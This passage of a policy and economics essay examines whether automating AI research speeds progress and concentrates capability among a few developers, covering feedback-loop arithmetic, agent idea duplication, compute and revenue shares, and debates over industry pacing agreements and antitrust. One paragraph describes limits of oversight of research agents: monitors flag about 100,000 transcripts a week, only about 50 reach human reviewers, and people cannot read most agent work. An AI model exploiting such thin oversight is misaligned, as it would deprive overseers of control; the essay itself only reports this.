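The loop can double the pace of progress without crossing the threshold. Suppose the product is 0.5, and new staff and chips would by themselves deliver one unit of algorithmic progress a year. The better AI that results delivers another half, the improvement from that half delivers a quarter, and so on, to a total of two. The pace would eventually double and stay there for as long as the developer kept adding staff and chips. By the same calculation, a threefold speed-up in methods needs a product of only about 0.67. METR's findings are therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion, though they make a stronger loop more likely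 than the September figures suggested. A pace that kept rising without faster growth in staff or compute would be evidence of a product above 1.

### Whether the leader gains most

The best argument that automation widens leads is that a developer can keep its research models to itself. Anthropic trained three stronger models between July and October 2026 and had released none of them when METR reported. Rivals couldn't use them or train on their outputs. Willison suspects something similar happened at OpenAI, where spending on agents jumped in late July. He guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

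The self-reports give a rough idea of how much a developer gains from exclusive use of a better model. Anthropic's staff reported about twice the productivity gain from the best internal model as from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Suppose a rival had only the weaker model and was otherwise equal. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling productivity makes methods improve about 1.4 times as fast. If the rival's methods become three times as efficient each year, six months of exclusive use would make the leader's methods about 1.25 times as efficient as the rival's. That would add only about a month to the leader's lead if rivals' effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The advantage becomes large only if the leader keeps replacing its private model with a better one before rivals catch up.

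Compute helps the leader more directly. With equally good models, a developer with ten times the chips can run ten times as many agents and experiments. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow Anthropic over the next year. But Anthropic has more compute than almost anyone else, so this finding may not apply to a smaller developer, whose agents might spend much of their time waiting for chips. How far agents can make up for running fewer experiments is as uncertain as it is for human researchers. If they can't, automation could make a shortage of chips a greater disadvantage. It could also reduce the advantage of having the best staff, because any developer could run capable agents.

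Parker Whitfill doubts that automated research would keep the leading developer ahead. Suppose a developer's sixth model builds its seventh, and the seventh builds the eighth. A fast follower that gets access to the eighth can use it to build a ninth without paying to develop the earlier models. The follower could then be ahead, having spent far less on research.

The leader can restrict access to its strongest models, though it would lose some sales, but this won't help if someone steals a model's parameters or a rival builds its own research models. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and if the main developers automate research within a few months of one another, none will have exclusive use of automated researchers for long. Whitfill's argument is therefore strongest where developers sell their best models promptly, and weaker for Anthropic in late 2026, when its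 best research models were private. Anthropic also seems to believe its methods could help rivals, since it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

A short delay could still become more important. Suppose a leader has three times the follower's effective compute, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year at both companies. The follower is then about five months behind. If automation doubles the growth rate at the leader immediately and at the follower six months later, the gap in effective compute grows from threefold to almost 12-fold. But the follower is then growing faster too, so it is still only about five and a half months behind. Whether this counts as a larger lead depends on what the leader can do with the wider gap before the follower closes it.

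Anthropic is also betting its business on automation, if Mowshowitz is right that its filing amounts to a plan to automate AI research. If agents failed to make its research much more productive, the company would still have to pay for capacity it had ordered long in advance, and rivals could catch up at the usual speed. If they succeeded, that capacity would look cheap. Other developers then have a reason to make the same bet even if they doubt it will pay off, because being the only one without automated research could be worse than wasting the money.

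### Which research suits agents

Cheap automated labour makes some research directions more attractive. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains in work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model cheaper to run or getting better answers from one that is already trained. An agent can test a change within minutes and try again. A new architecture is much harder to check, because its benefits may appear only in a large training run. Small ideas also become worth testing when they take an hour of an agent's time instead of a week of a researcher's.

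Even easily measured work can run out of easy gains. METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Earlier entries had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. Contributors estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, mostly because so many ideas failed. METR gave each AI model the optimised program and up to $10,000, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. At METR's rough estimate of $2,500 for each percentage point, people would have gained about 4% for that money. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples and leave the rest to people. METR started the agents from a record set in March, so newer models may well do better.

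This unevenness could produce spurts of progress that then stall. Suppose a training run has two stages that each use 50 units of compute, and agents can improve only one. Even if they cut that stage's compute to zero, the run would still use 50 units, so efficiency could at most double. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Software that already uses half of a chip's speed can't become more than twice as fast on that chip. A developer that moved its budget towards whatever agents did well would see rapid gains at first, but might neglect the stage that ended up limiting further progress.

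Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI optimise algorithms, from the broad ones that customers pay for. Progress in narrow capabilities could accelerate while progress in broad ones lagged, for instance because the broad ones need data that agents can't produce. A developer could then improve quickly on its own benchmarks without gaining much in the market.

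The limits may change, because agents are starting to help with judgement as well. When Anthropic compared people's research decisions with Claude's, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But CNA reports that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training. People therefore still choose the expensive experiments, and they spend more of their time on those choices and on supervising agents. They can't read much of what the agents do. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers.

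### Many agents, one source of ideas

Agents built on one model share its training, so their ideas may be more alike than those of people with different educations and careers. If a thousand agents all propose the same experiment, they add less than a thousand researchers would. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) shows how harmful such similarity could be. The result is purely theoretical, and the searchers it models could be people or machines.

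In the model, one of 16 boxes contains a prize, and eight searchers can each open one box. Each gets a clue that points to the right box 20% of the time. If they all follow their own clues, at least one finds the prize 83% of the time. If they share their clues and all open the most popular box, they succeed only 38% of the time. That box is a better guess than any single clue, but the group tries only one box. They would do better to ignore the clues and open eight different boxes, which works half the time.

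Nakajima then lets searchers copy a common source. With some probability, each repeats the same hidden clue instead of getting one of its own.

| Chance that each searcher copies | All follow their own clues | All open the most popular box | A coordinator assigns eight different boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 38% | 86% |
| 50% | 66% | 27% | 77% |
| 80% | 42% | 22% | 66% |
| 95% | 26% | 20% | 60% |

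If agents resemble searchers who copy 95% of the time, running eight of them is hardly better than running one, unless someone makes them try different things. At that rate of copying, two coordinated attempts would do as well as eight uncoordinated ones. Agreement among the agents would also be weak evidence that an idea was good. In one of Nakajima's examples, where searchers copy 40% of the time, a box named by two of them is more likely to hold the prize than a box named by six.

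Where real agents fall in this table is an empirical question. The model allows only one round of guesses, whereas agents can learn from failed experiments, and a developer can give them different instructions, past results or underlying AI models. Coordination should also be easier within a company than between rivals, because a developer can assign different directions to its own agents but not to its competitors'. If several developers relied on the same AI model for ideas, the industry could lose variety even if each company managed its own agents well.

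The penalty for duplication also depends on the kind of research. In Nakajima's model, the penalty disappears when evidence is plentiful, because the most popular box is then almost always the right one. Making a program run faster is close to that case, since agents can quickly measure every attempt. Choosing a new architecture is closer to the case of the 16 boxes, where clues are weak and there are few chances to open a box. A developer therefore has the most reason to protect variety in research that agents can't yet check easily. It can do this by reserving compute for people or models whose judgments differ from its main model's.

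## Whether capability concentrates in a few developers

Capability is concentrated when only a few developers can train models near the frontier. Revenue is concentrated when a few developers make most of the sales, and compute is concentrated when a few use most of the chips. The three don't always go together. Meta had plenty of compute in 2025 without a leading model, and a developer can release a strong open-weight model and earn little from it.

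### Measuring the three kinds of concentration

The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within two points of one another on the Artificial Analysis index in early 2026. In late October the best model classed as open-weight was 12 points behind the overall leader. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate progress and that others will struggle to catch up. Google's return to the leading group at the end of September suggests that others can still catch up, at least if they have Google's resources.

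At the end of 2025, compute was less concentrated than capability. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, with OpenAI alone using 10% to 15%. These shares are uncertain partly because it isn't clear how long chips take to install. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Recommendation systems, image and video models, and smaller developers of language models probably used much of the rest.

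AI compute could become much more concentrated within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's supply. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's supply tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow no faster than chip production.

Revenue is the hardest to measure, because Google and Meta sell AI as part of much larger businesses. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, received 69% of spending on generative AI in 2023. Anthropic was too small to be listed separately. Its annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualised.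 These figures don't measure market share, but they show that an early lead in sales did not prevent a rival from growing.

High concentration doesn't prove that a company can overcharge its customers, either. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that efficient companies can win a large market share while competition remains strong. Measured concentration also depends on how analysts define the market. Two developers could dominate coding agents and still have a small share of AI as a whole.

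### Why the frontier could narrow

A developer pays once to train a model, pays a smaller fixed amount to adapt it to each use, and then pays relatively little for each answer. Its average cost per answer therefore falls as it sells more of them. It can also spread the training cost over many products, because the same model can check code, edit text and plan a holiday. Korinek and Vipra think these economies of scale and scope push the market towards fewer developers.

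The number that can survive depends on how fast costs grow relative to sales. If customers spend R a year, developers keep a share m after paying to run their models, and staying at the frontier costs each of them F, the market can support at most

N = m × R / F

developers. Suppose customers spend $300 billion, developers keep half, and F is $50 billion. The market can support three. If F triples while spending only doubles, it can support two, but if spending quadruples, it can support four.

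Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell whether the market or the cost of frontier training would grow faster. They cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier training had grown about threefold a year. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster, and in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it was a year earlier. The company's compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 had risen 3.8-fold. But one company's growth overstates the market's if some of its customers came from rivals.

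Margins have also changed since 2024, when Korinek and Vipra reported that prices barely covered the cost of running models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $6.80 for every dollar it spent serving customers. A developer with margins like that can put much of the money into its next model, while a weaker rival has to rely on investors or a parent company.

This can move chips from one developer to another. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks buying by Anthropic and OpenAI probably also helped push up the hourly price of renting chips by about 30% that year. Smaller developers that rent their chips would have to pay more.

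Hiring adds to the leading developers' advantage, because researchers want to work with strong colleagues and a lot of compute. A new company often has to pay them extra to leave a leading developer. Training more researchers takes years, and fewer of the people who could teach them stay in universities. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with online platforms, where years of costly competition often left only one or two firms. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT users gain little when other people join, but developers can learn from their users' data. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this effect using the ratio of how strongly use generates valuable data to how quickly data lose their value. Above a critical ratio, the industry tends towards a natural monopoly, even if nobody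 behaves anticompetitively. Joshua Gans, whom Korinek and Vipra cite, shows that laggards can gain more from data than leaders if the benefit of extra data falls quickly enough. The frequent changes of leader since 2024 fit Gans's result better than they fit a tendency towards monopoly.

Developers with enough money have been able to enter the market. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described GPT-4 as far ahead of its competitors. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking, and xAI was in third place less than two years after its founding. Less wealthy entrants did worse. Microsoft hired Inflection AI's founders and most of its staff in March 2024 as part of a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

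### Why followers might keep up

Replication gets cheaper every year, and by one measure open-weight models were only about four months behind the frontier in early 2026. But the supply of open-weight models depends on what companies choose to release. Epoch AI notes that Baidu opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed models.

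A more general argument is that extra compute buys less and less. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose budget grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" follower that always spends $1,000. For both, the loss is

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is effective compute in FLOP. They start level, with 10^20 FLOP each. Cheaper hardware then multiplies what a dollar buys by 1.4 a year, and better algorithms multiply it by another 2.8. Working through the formula gives these results:

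| Years | Leader's budget | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, because both losses approach the floor of 1.7. Under the scaling law OpenAI's researchers published in 2020, the gap peaks after about nine or ten years.

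The follower falls further behind in time, though, even as the gap in loss closes. It reaches the leader's third-year loss in about year 6 and the leader's tenth-year loss in about year 19. The model therefore predicts convergence only if the last small improvements in loss matter little.

Small differences between models may matter a lot. OpenAI's o1 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but was far more capable. Long tasks also magnify small differences. A model that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 50-step task 61% of the time, but one that is 95% reliable completes it only 8% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader's advantage lasts longer when a task needs several correct answers in a row, and they acknowledge that tiny differences may decide contests between competing agents.

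Their model also assumes that both developers learn to predict the same fixed body of text, and the researchers are unsure whether convergence would hold for reinforcement learning or synthetic data. It further assumes that the follower gets every algorithmic improvement immediately. If the follower got none and benefited only from cheaper hardware, the gap would peak at about 0.55 after nearly six years, so the prediction depends heavily on how well methods spread.

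The data partly support this. Among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the gap to the best model on the MMLU-Pro benchmark narrowed. When the researchers used model size as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. A customer with a fixed budget may therefore get close to the frontier well before a developer with a fixed budget does.

### Four kinds of breakthrough

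Suppose a large developer has 100 units of compute and a small one has 10, and one of them finds a method that triples the small developer's efficiency. The method would also triple the large developer's efficiency if its gain were the same at every scale, but would multiply it by 7.9 if the gain grew with scale as the transformer's did.

| The method | Gap in effective compute if the large developer finds it | Gap if the small developer finds it |
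|---|---|---|
| Secret, equal gain at every scale | 30-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Secret, larger gain at large scale | 79-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Leaked, equal gain at every scale | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| Leaked, larger gain at large scale | 26-fold | 26-fold |

If a method stays secret and helps equally at every scale of compute, its discoverer gains an advantage, whatever the discoverer's size. If rivals' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a secret method that triples effective compute gives a lead of about five months, or less if someone rediscovers it sooner. AlphaFold 2 may be the closest example of this case. A small academic team largely reproduced it in about seven months. Nobody seems to have measured how AlphaFold 2's advantage varied with compute, but the team's success suggests that a rival didn't need an enormous budget.

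**If the method stays secret and helps more at large scale**, a large developer that discovers it gains most, adding about nine months to its lead at the same growth rate. A small developer that discovers it has an unusually good reason to raise money quickly, because it would need only 23 units of compute to match the large developer, compared with 33 for a method that helps equally at every scale. The closest example is OpenAI's o1, since reinforcement learning probably works better on a stronger base model, but DeepSeek's R1 followed after about four months. A research model used only inside the company could stay exclusive for longer.

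When an algorithmic improvement leaks to rivals and helps equally at every scale, customers get cheaper or better models and developers keep their relative positions. The discoverer's advantage lasts only until rivals finish their next training run, perhaps three months. Newer activation functions and ways of encoding token positions fit this description.

When an algorithmic advance leaks and helps more at large scale, the developers with the most compute benefit for as long as they keep their lead in compute. The clearest example is the transformer, which Google published but OpenAI was quicker to scale up. A developer with a tenth of the compute falls further behind in model quality, but it still needs only ten times as much compute to catch up.

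When a method leaks, its discoverer loses the advantage of being the only developer to have it, but larger developers keep the advantage of size. If most important methods work better at scale, publishing them would help wealthy developers reach the frontier more than it would help small ones.

### Export controls, disclosure and antitrust law

If chip export controls widened the compute gap from 10-fold to 20-fold, the gap in effective compute would also double for a leaked method that helps equally at every scale. For a method like the transformer, which helps more at larger scales, it would grow from 26-fold to 70-fold. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the United States and China is unlikely to narrow much in the two or three years after April 2026, because of export controls and China's difficulties in making advanced chips. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap in AI may be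 widening. But Chinese developers can rent foreign chips through the cloud or obtain smuggled ones, and domestic production could eventually catch up.

Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring developers to share research results and give outsiders prompt access to their best tools. In the example, disclosing secrets would cut a 30-fold gap to 10-fold, but a 79-fold gap only to 26-fold. But mandatory disclosure would reduce the reward for finding new methods and could spread dangerous capabilities. Korinek and Vipra accept that safety may sometimes have to come before competition. Existing rules may also be too slow. The European Union's Digital Markets Act generally applies to companies that have met its size criteria for three years, while the lead in AI has often changed within months.

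Antitrust law limits the agreements developers can make with each other. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that US courts treat agreements made only to restrict output as illegal, whatever their motive, but weigh the benefits and harms of a restriction that is part of a legitimate joint project. Developers that fund safety research together but set their own timetables therefore face much less legal risk than developers that agree to slow down.

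An exemption for joint research could also concentrate capability. If the three leading developers shared their methods only with one another, none would keep an advantage over the other two from its own secrets, but each could use the methods of all three to compete with everyone else.

### Who gains if developers slow down together

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among developers in democratic countries, and eventually agreements that include China. The second step might limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI, and he said some forms of it would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that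 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours.

By 21 September, plaintiffs had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) calls the request broad, while PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's proposal as narrow.

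Officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already allows some safety cooperation. But the policy he cited covers sharing technical information about cyber threats, and doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on a pace of development. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether such agreements need special protection.

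Many critics think a slowdown would protect the leaders. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only established companies could afford the new rules. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares such rules to an approval process designed by drug companies and too expensive for makers of generic drugs. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Alberto reports that China's Global Times accused Amodei of using "regulatory monopolies" to hold China back.

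Amodei replies that his preferred version would slow only the best models and would not restrict developers that are catching up. He says this would hurt the leaders' business and help challengers, including those with open-weight models. He points to California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported and that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. The exemption helps start-ups, but the rivals most likely to overtake Anthropic are probably too large to qualify.

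Others oppose a slowdown because they think it would erode the leader's position. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Donald Trump says the United States can't afford to lose its lead over China and that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei himself accepts that the size of the US lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down.

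Both predictions can be right, depending on which developers the limits affect. Suppose a leader has three times a follower's effective compute, and each developer's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At half speed, 15-fold growth would take two years.

| Who slows to half speed | Gap in effective compute | Leader's lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Stays threefold | About 5 months |
| Both | Stays threefold | About 10 months |
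| Only the leader | Disappears in about 10 months | Falls to zero |

A limit on every developer would double the lead as measured in time, as critics fear, but the lead would disappear if the limit applied only to the leader. US models have led Chinese ones by seven months on average. By the same calculation, that lead would last about 14 months if only US developers halved their speed. It could last longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances, since they would have less to copy.

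By contrast, a general slowdown in discovery would narrow a capability lead that comes from secrets, provided secrets leaked as quickly as before. In the earlier example, a developer found a twofold gain every three months and kept each one secret for six months, so it always had a fourfold advantage. If all developers made discoveries at half the speed, its advantage would fall to twofold, though it would still be about six months ahead.

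Amodei wants to protect the US lead with tighter chip controls and action against distillation while developers slow down. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in the New Indian Express, challenges this, citing a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader may pause while a laggard sprints to overtake it. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, but not when it has fewer chips. The article also questions whether anyone could verify a speed limit, because a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' queries.

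A developer that slows down alone takes the largest commercial risk. In November, Anthropic announced a pre-training delay of at least six weeks. That is almost as long as the median top-ranked model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index, which is seven weeks.
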